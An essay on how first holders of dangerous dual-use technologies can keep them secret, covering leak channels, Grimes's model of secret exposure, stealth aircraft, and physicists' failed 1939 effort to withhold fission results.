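# Secrecy, single-firm development and the military use of dangerous dual-use technologies

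## The choices open to whoever first holds a dangerous technology

A dual-use technology serves both peaceful and military (or otherwise harmful) ends. Nuclear fission, for example, drives power stations and atomic bombs. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) gives the example of Betaflight, a free program for controlling small drones, which Ukrainian manufacturers now use to build kamikaze drones. Whoever first holds such a technology, whether a lone inventor, a company or a laboratory, must decide how much of it to release, to whom and in what form, usually before anyone knows all the uses it will have.

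The term "dual-use" has a narrow and a broad meaning. Righetti and Boulanin trace it to the 1990s, when the US Office of Technology Assessment used it to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had civilian purposes. Export-control officials still use this narrow meaning. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's regulation, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses, including software and technology. Elsewhere, the term now also covers any technology with a good main purpose and a harmful use that its developers did not intend. Artificial intelligence fits both meanings, as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) pointed out early on. The paper applied the term both to AI systems and to the knowledge of how to design them.

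The broad meaning of "dual use" is too loose because it covers almost everything, including kitchen knives. *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (Forge, 2009) proposed that the classification should depend on whether people actually have the capacity and willingness to use a thing for bad ends, not on whether such use is merely possible. This restriction is sensible, but applying it requires the first holder to know a good deal about strangers' abilities and intentions. The definition is even less settled for AI. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability and borrowed one from a 2023 US executive order, which covered high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. One example in the order was making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

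A capability is what a technology makes possible, and an application is a particular product or use built on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also includes in a capability how competently a person or system performs a task, and under what conditions. The chain reaction gave physicists the capability to release energy from uranium on a large scale, with applications ranging from ship engines to bombs. The US military thought of the ship engine first. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the Navy saw fission as a possible power source for ships, while the armed services showed little interest in a weapon.

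A holder can choose which applications to build, but the underlying capability remains general and moves into other settings. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on drone swarms and other tools for disaster relief, treats dual use as both a property of products and a movement of capabilities between settings. A system for mapping floods may later support border surveillance without any new invention.

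### The five choices

The case for withholding some information rests on the idea of an information hazard, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes the hazard that an enemy grows stronger by learning something from the hazard that a competitor does. A company and its government may therefore want to keep the same document secret for different reasons. The difference matters when the customer is an army, because the sale may not weaken the company against its competitors.

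Publication is normal practice in science. It spreads the benefits fastest because anyone can build on the result, but it also gives armed forces and criminals the same capability. Bostrom thinks that the right response to an information hazard is in many cases to ignore the hazard, because ignorance is also dangerous and restrictions on knowledge have often served special interests. He cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that openness in peacetime makes a country militarily stronger, even if other countries stay secretive.

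Righetti and Boulanin describe openness as a continuum, in which a developer can leave out the most dangerous details, release the work in stages while watching for misuse, give access only to users who have agreed to conditions, or release a version with reduced abilities. AI companies combine several of these measures when they restrict access to their models.

Another choice is to stop work. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to put the genome of a virus possibly linked to cancer into a common gut bacterium, but halted the experiment after a colleague warned that the new strain might infect people. Stopping also gives up the technology's benefits, and it does not prevent others from continuing.

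Full secrecy means hiding the technology itself, so that outsiders do not know that it exists or works. The idea is at least as old as Leonardo da Vinci, who wrote that he would not publish his plans for submarines because evil men would use them to sink ships with their crews aboard. John Napier, the inventor of logarithms, reportedly kept a new kind of artillery secret and spoke against new weapons on his deathbed. As far as these stories show, neither man had a close competitor.

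A more commercial option is single-firm development, in which one firm builds the applications, sells or uses them, and keeps the method secret. The last option is to hand the technology to a government, as the physicist Leo Szilard did in the 1930s with his patents on the chain reaction. The government then decides how to use it, and whether the handover makes war less likely depends entirely on that government.

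Full secrecy and single-firm development both use locked doors and confidentiality agreements, but they fail in different ways. A firm that sells results reveals with every sale that the technology works. It also cannot rely on patents to protect its central method, because a patent normally grants a temporary monopoly in exchange for disclosure. It has to depend on trade secrecy, which Bostrom says competitors can get around by watching how the firm produces and markets its goods, taking the product apart, or hiring away the staff. Firms respond by making things in-house and paying people to stay.

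Full secrecy avoids these attacks as long as nobody suspects anything. The historian Steven Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, observes that knowing a secret exists already gives an outsider some information about it. Bostrom adds that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into finding it. A fully secret project therefore also has to hide the fact that it is keeping a secret, and a clumsy attempt to do so can be worse than not trying.

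### Possibility, method, skill and materials

The holder of a dangerous technology can hide that it is possible, how to make it, and the skill and materials needed to make it. The history of the atomic bomb shows that one of these can become known while others stay hidden.

Merely knowing that a dangerous technology is possible can help an outsider develop it. Bostrom calls the danger from a general idea an idea hazard, and the danger from specifics, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, a data hazard. The idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that it works removes the fear of spending a fortune on nothing. Before 1945, many scientists on both sides thought a fission weapon was impossible or too costly for wartime. The bombing of Hiroshima ended that doubt. In Shapin's account,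 it also revealed the biggest secret of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, which was that such a weapon could exist at all.

The method of building the bomb stayed secret longer, although the American government released part of it. Within days of Hiroshima it published the Smyth Report, a history of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, which covered the physics of chain reactions and the basic techniques for making fissile material. Soviet scientists read it avidly in translation. Officials had judged that everything in it was already well known in the field, would soon come out, or wasn't essential to building a bomb. The information they withheld was closer to engineering. Dennis notes that the report contained little about the plutonium bomb, and counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the project's real secrets.

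Some of the knowledge a builder needs has never been written down. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, borrows a distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy, and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing that nobody has recorded and perhaps nobody can. Carrigan's example is Iran's programme to enrich uranium in centrifuges. The engineers had the materials and plenty of information, yet a significant number of their machines went out of balance and disintegrated. The technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and a trace of sweat is enough to wreck a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The programme probably lost some weeks, as well as the centrifuges, before they discovered this.

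Experts can also underestimate how hard a weapon is to build. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the weapon would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi wrote in The Independent.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a weapons programme, but makes early failures more frequent and the whole effort slower and more expensive. The most striking case in Dennis is the Livermore laboratory, which the United States set up in 1952 as a second centre for weapons design. Its staff had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. But Livermore was trying out novel designs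 and materials, so the failures are weaker evidence of how hard it is to copy a working bomb. The Soviet Union took four years to copy one, even with stolen plans, but it also had to build an entire nuclear industry in that time, which makes it hard to tell how much of the delay came from a lack of skill.

Where a technology needs rare materials, controlling them may be the strongest barrier. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan of 1946, proposed controlling uranium and letting the knowledge spread, on the reasoning that thousands of tons of ore are much harder to move unseen than facts. The plan failed because of Cold War mistrust. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg similarly concludes that, in the decades since, keeping the general nuclear secrets proved impossible, while restricting raw materials, processes and key components proved workable with considerable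 political pressure.

The first public product therefore permanently reveals that the technology is possible. The method stays partly secret, depending on what buyers can learn by taking the product apart or, if the firm sells only the product's results, by studying those. Skill and materials remain the best protected because the product usually contains neither, but that protection also weakens over time. When biologists began copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work; now, as Dennis points out, laboratories buy a machine. A firm that builds its skill into equipment for customers gives up some of its own protection.

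### Whether anyone can keep a technology from arriving

All of this assumes that others are trying to develop the technology, or soon will be. Bostrom (2009) generalized this assumption in *The Future of Humanity* as the technological completion conjecture, which states that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The reasoning is that even if nobody funds a line of research, general progress in instruments and understanding will eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort completes it.

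Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to achieve, or people might never develop a technology that they could develop. The conjecture is also weaker than it sounds because it sets no date, so it is consistent with a delay of a month or of two centuries. Charles Babbage conceived his mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but most of it was not built until 1991. People also do not necessarily use a capability once they have obtained it.

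The study of tacit knowledge offers an objection. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned the craft from the old, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been "uninvented". Building them again would partly mean reinventing them. Losing a capability this way does not strictly contradict the conjecture, which concerns only whether humanity obtains it in the first place. The objection does more to weaken the fatalism that people draw from the conjecture, the belief that a capability once in the world stays there whatever anyone does. However, the reinventors would start with the knowledge that such weapons had worked.

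The only option left to a first holder is delay, and the length of the delay varies a great deal. Sandberg surveyed attempts to ban or control technologies and found that none of the bans was completely effective. The attempts tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible installations, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority decided. They tended to fail when the technology was cheap to develop out of sight and the incentives were strong.

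### Three tests

Full secrecy and single-firm development both have to pass three tests, and it is possible to pass one and fail the others.

The lead time is how long the first holder remains the only one with the capability. A leak can end it, and so can independent discovery, which security measures can't prevent. How much lead time the holder needs depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to keep a weapon from one side in a war needs the secret to outlast the war, while a firm that means to build every application itself needs it to last until they are built. Developing the technology faster does not always help. Bostrom considers a country that is far ahead of its enemy in weapons but can keep only about one generation beyond the enemy's level secret. If it introduces new generations more quickly, the gap stays the same and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner.

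Full secrecy allows hardly any of the technology's benefits, unless one counts the harm avoided. A single firm can deliver some, limited by what it can build and is willing to sell.

While full secrecy holds, only the holder and any government that has been told the secret can turn the technology to war. Under single-firm development, the technology can be put to military use even if the method stays secret, because an army can buy the finished product like any other customer.

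## How technical secrets get out

The first holder of a technology loses its lead when someone else acquires the same capability. An outsider can make the same discovery, work backwards from what the holder sells and buys, learn from the holder's staff, or spy. Outsiders learn different things through each channel, and the holder can block some channels more easily than others.

### Independent discovery

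Independent discovery is the hardest channel to close, because nothing passes from the holder of the secret to the outsider. It also gives the outsider the most, because developing the technology from scratch teaches the practical skill needed to make it work, which a spy doesn't get from stolen documents.

The classic evidence is a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time, which Ogburn and Thomas (1922) collected in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* According to Kelly (2010), the two sociologists searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, and found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

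The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are working on the problem. Nobody knew how large that number had to be, because lists of multiple discoveries record only the people who succeeded. Merton therefore warned funding agencies that if they cut "duplicate" projects, a discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a while. By the same reasoning, the first holder of a discovery has a longer lead when few competent people are working on the problem.

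Merton had made a bolder proposal in 1961, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple and that those made by only one person need special explanation. One example of multiple discovery is the work of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist. Many of his discoveries were still unknown after his death, so he had in effect kept them fully secret, but other people made them again without having seen his work.

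A more basic defect of such lists, Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, is that their compilers did not count discoveries made only once, so the lists show only that multiple discovery is possible. Researchers who do count find low rates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein model in a shared database, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. The figure for American patents is about 0.02%, but it covers only cases that went to a formal dispute. If the chance of rediscovery is 2 or 3% a year, it is more likely than not that nobody else will make an abandoned discovery within twenty years.

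That rate applies to discoveries picked at random, most of which matter little. Important discoveries are more likely to be made again by someone else, because researchers crowd into problems that look important. The most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy guesses that the rate for an important discovery is 10% a year, at which the chance of twenty years without a second discoverer would fall to 12%. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies, which found that two or more teams invented almost every one at nearly the same time.

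Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for multiples, which are discoveries made independently more than once. They counted papers as the same discovery if the papers independently displaced the same older reference in later citations. Breakthroughs tended to be multiples, and a few had very many discoverers. Merton's model, a Poisson distribution, would instead have the number of discoverers cluster around an average. The test is loose, however, because two papers can displace the same older work without containing the same idea.

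A secret is therefore safest from independent discovery when outsiders do not see why the subject matters or are busy with something else. Soviet and American mathematics drifted apart in this way during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for twenty years on a problem of a kind that, it turned out, Soviet researchers had studied extensively. A technology with obvious military or commercial value has much less of this protection, and loses most of it once the holder demonstrates the technology in public.

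### Products and purchases

Buyers can take a product apart, and an AI company's rivals can train their own models on its model's answers. Outsiders may also learn a good deal before a product is on sale, because a firm preparing to make something new orders materials and machines, leases buildings and advertises for unusual specialists. Its suppliers see the orders, which mainly show what the firm is attempting and on what scale. To reveal less, the firm can spread its orders over many suppliers, buy through intermediaries or make parts itself. It can also file patents it doesn't intend to use, so that rivals can't tell which one points to the next product.

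In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published what seems to have been the first systematic study of how quickly such information reaches rivals, based on data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had details of what it was and how it worked within about a year.

These times are short, but they describe ordinary industrial technology, much of which firms may not have guarded very closely. They are also averages, so they would not show the few secrets that lasted for decades, and they presumably depend on how much firms had noticed of what their rivals knew.

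A firm that learns how a rival's process works also can't necessarily use it right away. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how quickly ideas spread through the American economy by how long others took to cite them. Between firms, the most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations miss rivals who copy quietly and include ideas nobody tried to hide, so the two studies don't measure the same thing. Still, a gap of several years between learning about a technology and building on it fits with what the first bomb-makers found about skill.

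### Staff who leave or talk

Employees know the parts of a method that the product does not reveal. An engineer who changes jobs also takes tacit knowledge along, so hiring a rival's staff is one of the few ways to obtain it. Employees can also share know-how without leaving. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that much of the know-how engineers need is too specialised to appear in any publication, and that the people most likely to have it work for competing firms. Asking them can save long and expensive development.

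Besides paying people to stay, firms can divide up the work so that few of them know all of it. The simplest measure is to tell fewer people, and there is a formula for how much that helps. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, devised it to show that a faked moon landing, or a suppressed cure for cancer, would need far too many silent participants to stay hidden. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a probability p of giving it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so is

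φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the yearly rate of exposure. The probability that the secret has come out by year t is then

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

and if the number of insiders stays the same, this becomes

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The formula as first published multiplied the current rate by the elapsed time, even when the number of insiders was changing. In one example, 5,000 people took part in a single event and then gradually died. The calculated probability that their secret had come out rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because a secret can't become unexposed. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the multiplication with an integral about five weeks later. The results for a constant number of insiders did not change.

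Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM gave the lowest estimate, about 4 in a million per person per year, counting all 30,000 National Security Agency staff as insiders. At that rate, a group can keep the risk of exposure below 5% for five years with about 2,500 members, for ten years with 1,257 and for fifty years with 251.

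The estimates of p are uncertain. The FBI case gives a rate 60 times higher, which would lower the five-year limit to about 42 people. Grimes deliberately overstated the number of insiders, which pushes p down. But p is also pushed up because the sample can't include secrets that nobody has exposed.

The formula also gives odd results for very large groups. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed one, so the modelled average can't exceed one exposure a year, however many people know the secret. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses weekly rates instead. With these, a plot involving some 887,000 drug-company employees reaches an even chance of exposure in 11 weeks, compared with about 37 weeks using yearly rates. For a project with a few thousand insiders, the choice of unit makes almost no difference.

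Grimes says that the model covers only exposure from within. This is cautious for an argument against conspiracy theories, since outside investigators could only expose a plot sooner. For a secret technology, however, the omission makes the model overestimate how long the secret will last. Spies can break in from outside, and a foreign laboratory can reinvent a bomb independently, a risk that doesn't apply to a conspiracy such as a faked moon landing. The model also treats any leak as the end of the secret, although an outsider with a leaked design may still have years of work to do.

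### Espionage

Espionage gives an outsider the holder's written records, and sometimes the help of an insider who can explain them. The best-known case is the Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, separately passed on information. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, closely followed the American design.

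Soviet scientists learned from stolen plans which approach had worked and avoided some dead ends, although the Soviet Union still had to build its nuclear industry. Recipients of stolen information also have to decide whether to believe it. Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb programme, suspected that the material might be a deception, and Soviet physicists checked much of it for themselves.

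An organization with a secret can slow a spy by dividing up the work so that no one person sees all of it, but this also slows its own staff. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, let scientists discuss problems across the whole laboratory to finish the bomb sooner, and this let Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there who was spying for the Soviet Union, hear those discussions too.

The case also gives a rough check on Grimes's formula. For a laboratory with 5,000 insiders over two and a half years, the formula gives a leak probability of about 5% at the PRISM rate and about 83% at the FBI rate. At least three people at Los Alamos are now known to have spied. A foreign intelligence service looks for sympathisers, encourages them and gives them a safe way to pass on documents, so the leak rate of a project that nobody is trying to penetrate is a poor guide to the risk for a targeted project.

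### Adding up the channels

If each channel has a constant yearly rate and the channels operate independently, their rates add. Suppose, purely for illustration, that independent discovery has a rate of 0.2 a year, or once in five years on average, and that espionage and staff leaks each have a rate of 0.1. The total rate is then 0.4 a year, so a developer's lead would last 1/0.4, or 2.5 years, on average, although half of such leads would end within about 1.7 years. The chance that the developer would still be the only one with the technology after five years is exp(−0.4 × 5), or about 14%.

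Even if the holder caught every spy and silenced every member of staff, a level of security nobody has ever had, the rate of independent discovery would still be 0.2 a year. The mean lead would only double, to five years, and the chance of remaining the only holder for five years would rise to only about 37%.

This result depends heavily on the rate of independent discovery. A rate of 0.2 is twice what Clancy supposes for an important discovery and about eight times the rate for a typical scientific paper.

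| Yearly rate of independent discovery | Chance of five years alone, with espionage and staff leaks | Chance of five years alone, with neither |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the example) | 14% | 37% |
| 0.1 (Clancy's guess for an important discovery) | 22% | 61% |
| 0.025 (a typical paper) | 32% | 88% |

Security measures achieve most when hardly anyone else is working on the problem. If several well-funded teams are close behind, even very good security delays them only a little.

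Real rates change over time and depend on one another. Independent discovery becomes more likely as instruments improve. A small leak, such as a rumour that the technology works, may make it more likely still by bringing more researchers into the field. The example also assumes that the holder has not yet sold any products. Once a firm starts selling, its products add another rate to the sum.

### Governments and firms as keepers of secrets

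Leak rates may depend on who holds the secret. In 2019 Ruby, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, considered whether governments or industry had been better at keeping powerful technologies secret. Ruby wanted to know which of the two someone should prefer if they can influence where a dangerous technology is developed.

There is a reasonable argument that governments can protect secrets better than firms. A government can imprison people for giving away a secret, while a firm can usually only sue, and a competitor may treat the damages as a cost of doing business. Ruby's example is Uber's $245 million settlement with Google over driverless-car technology, which may not have exceeded what the technology was worth. Governments can also impose secrecy orders on private inventors, which gives them some power over independent discovery at home.

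Governments are also practised at deception, which can protect a secret even after it has leaked. Suppose a spy plane can reach 10 kilometres, and the enemy receives this figure along with planted reports of 5, 8 and 15. The enemy then has the true figure but can't easily tell which one it is. How well this works depends on how hard it is to check a claim. False keys to an encrypted file would be useless, because the enemy could try five keys in moments. Most technical methods fall between these two cases, because an outsider can test a recipe in a laboratory but may need expensive equipment.

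The threat of prison and the use of deception did little to protect atomic secrets from the Soviet Union, the most important rival after 1945. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall spied out of political conviction, and the threat of prison did not stop them. A British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb, and Hall was never charged. Deception would have been hard to sustain because Soviet intelligence had several sources in one laboratory and could compare their reports, and Soviet physicists could repeat the measurements.

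The government had more success keeping the Manhattan Project secret from others. German physicists interned by the British were astonished by the news of Hiroshima, and the project's leaders also kept the work secret from most of Congress. Weak German intelligence was part of the reason for this success, but the secret lasted until the war with Germany was over, in a project that employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making.

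Ruby came to no firm conclusion, and thought it might be unfair to compare driverless cars with nuclear weapons because the stakes with nuclear weapons are so much higher. Some targets also attract more spying than others, and Ruby suspected that more people try to infiltrate Apple than American military laboratories. A government would probably keep a given secret better than a firm facing the same spies. But a government that takes over a technology may attract spies who would have ignored the firm, and most successes on either side go unseen.

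### Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft show how a technology can stay exclusive for decades after its secrets get out. In 1974 the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA set out to cut by a factor of ten the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft. Detection distance varies with the fourth root of an aircraft's radar signature, so the signature had to shrink by a factor of 10,000. Most of the reduction came from the aircraft's shape, and some came from radar-absorbing materials.

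Part of the theory behind American stealth aircraft came from the Soviet Union. Westwick (2021) recounts in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* that Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Soviet military radar institute, filled gaps in the theory of how objects scatter radar waves and published his work openly. American designers read it in an Air Force translation. The Soviet Union also knew about the American project by 1975, within a year of the first concept studies, because its analysts read trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. The Pentagon did not raise the programme to the highest level of secrecy until 1976, and admitted that it existed in 1980. It revealed the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, in 1988, five years after deploying it.

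The principle was therefore public and the project known, but other countries still struggled to build a stealth aircraft. Russia and China first flew their own stealth fighters in 2010 and 2011, about three decades after the F-117's first flight. Westwick attributes much of the difficulty to manufacturing. Workers at the two contractors, Lockheed and Northrop, had to form unusual panels and curves to unprecedented tolerances, and many of the radar-absorbing materials changed their properties with temperature, pressure and humidity. Designers worked in the same building as production staff so that the staff could tell them what was impossible to make. Kelly Johnson, who founded the Lockheed division responsible, said the Soviets could not have copied an earlier spy plane even from its blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium as required.

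Johnson was praising his own workshop, and skill was not the only obstacle. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and a stealth programme is very expensive even for a country that knows how to run one. It is hard to say how much of the thirty years each factor explains, but a lack of information about the basic idea explains very little.

Secrecy protected the details, but it had drawbacks. Security added perhaps 15% to the cost of the B-2, the stealth bomber that Northrop built, and separated its designers from the shop floor, where the most valuable knowledge was. Leaks also had some uses. Published estimates of the B-2's radar signature ranged from 5 square metres down to a millionth of a square metre, which made it harder for Soviet analysts to know what to believe, and the Central Intelligence Agency did not entirely object. The government also had a reason to reveal the secret, since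 a weapon can't deter an enemy that has never heard of it.

A firm that relied on skill to protect a dual-use technology would be less secure in one respect than the builders of stealth aircraft, who relied on it too. Stealth had no commercial use, so the builders' only customer was a government that also wanted to protect the technology, and no rival could buy an aircraft and take it apart.

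## The physicists' attempt to keep the chain reaction secret

In early 1939, some physicists realised that uranium might make a bomb. Unlike the builders of stealth aircraft, they had no government to guard their work at first, and a few of them tried to keep the possibility secret by agreement among scientists. The attempt collapsed that April. A second attempt, in 1940, succeeded, but by then the war had made physicists more willing to accept secrecy, and the American government soon took over enforcing it.

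When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus may undergo fission, splitting in two and releasing energy and a few more neutrons. If those neutrons split other nuclei, the result can be a self-sustaining chain reaction. Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another. If k is below 1, the chain dies out, and a reactor running steadily holds k at exactly 1. If k is 2, the number of fissions doubles with each generation, and the eightieth generation alone would need 2^80 atoms, about as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. Some neutrons always escape or are absorbed by other materials, so each fission has to release well over one neutron to keep the chain going. The number of neutrons released per fission was therefore the most important figure to keep secret in the spring of 1939.

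### The patent of 1934

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. His 1934 patent application described a chain of nuclear reactions carried by neutrons or similar particles, and a machine to turn the heat into power. It also mentioned that a large enough mass could explode. It did not identify a substance in which any of this would happen, because nobody knew of one. In one of its examples, carbon and beryllium would pass neutrons back and forth, some of them in bound pairs, which are unstable. The historian Alex Wellerstein told the researcher Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that Szilard had the germ of a good idea along with many wrong ones, and that no experiment supported any of them.

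British law allowed an inventor to assign a weapons patent to the Crown and ask for secrecy. Szilard assigned his patent to the Admiralty, and it stayed unpublished until 1949. Historians disagree about his aim. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes the patent as an attempt to control the idea by the only means then open to a scientist. Szilard had warned the government that there was a small but real chance of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. In 1935 he also proposed to Frederick Lindemann, head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves.

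Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted official attention. Military and technical experts had to see a secret patent, and they might then pay for research. Szilard did not think a patent would stop German physicists. The letter to Lindemann shows that he did want to restrict results, but a secret patent could hide only its own text. He may well have had both motives, since in 1939 and 1940 he pressed for both secrecy and government money.

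Officials had good reason to take little interest. The patent described a chain reaction that would follow if some nuclear reaction started by one neutron released more than one. Leading British physicists thought the scheme unworkable, and they were right about the reactions Szilard had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money, and they found the idea of secrecy in science alien. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw the patent, since he could not make the process work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were discovering fission in Berlin that month, and when the news reached Szilard in January he cancelled the letter by telegram.

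### The appeal of 1939

Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to reach Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Italy, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, the two men most likely to look for neutrons from fission. Szilard recalls in *America 1938 through November 1940* that a feverish cold kept him in bed for a week or more, and that by the time he recovered Fermi had already discussed the idea at a meeting in Washington. Szilard asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to urge secrecy on Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When the two went to ask him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. Most physicists who had considered the matter shared Fermi's doubts.

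The approach to the physicists in Paris went badly from the start. Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February about the danger of bombs, but he asked for nothing definite and said that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about another matter and mentioned that he was working on fission, but did not bring up secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

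The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn used it to detect the neutrons in an afternoon. Fermi's group confirmed the result, and the Columbia teams estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They sent their papers to the American journal *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi not to publish. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and asked the journal to hold the papers.

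After the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission. He also argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot-Curie would have to stop publishing too, because otherwise they could read his results while he could not read theirs.

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled Halban a detailed plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing. The recorded date would protect their claim to priority, since credit is the main thing a scientist loses by keeping quiet. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support, as did a competing group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington.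 The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted that a fission bomb was possible and thought military experts would find out anything important anyway.

Joliot-Curie declined. In Weart's account, the French physicists later recalled several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team expected others to publish first, which might cost them the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. They thought a bomb was many years away and that copies of secret papers would reach Germany and the Soviet Union in any case. They also doubted that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the pact more plausible.

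The belief that the secret was already out also helped to end it, in both France and the United States. An American news service had wrongly described the French finding as confirmation of work already announced at the Carnegie Institution. The Carnegie group had seen only delayed neutrons, a by-product of fission too scarce to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie cabled that the American proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and cited this news. Szilard cabled back to correct the error, but the French still chose to publish. In New York, George Pegram, the administrator who had to decide for Columbia, gave up on secrecy as well. According to Szilard, Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew the Columbia results, and Pegram concluded that they were out. Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, under a promise of secrecy.

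The French team's next paper appeared on 22 April and estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn the government and begin experiments. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences. Weart concludes that it set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

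It is harder to say how much delay silence would have caused. The discovery of fission was public, and newspapers were already writing about atomic weapons. But only the Paris and Columbia teams were then doing this kind of experiment, though both believed that laboratories everywhere were racing them. If both had kept quiet, they might have delayed the government programmes by some months. The French team greatly overestimated how quickly others would make the discovery independently, so secrecy seemed pointless to them when it might still have been useful.

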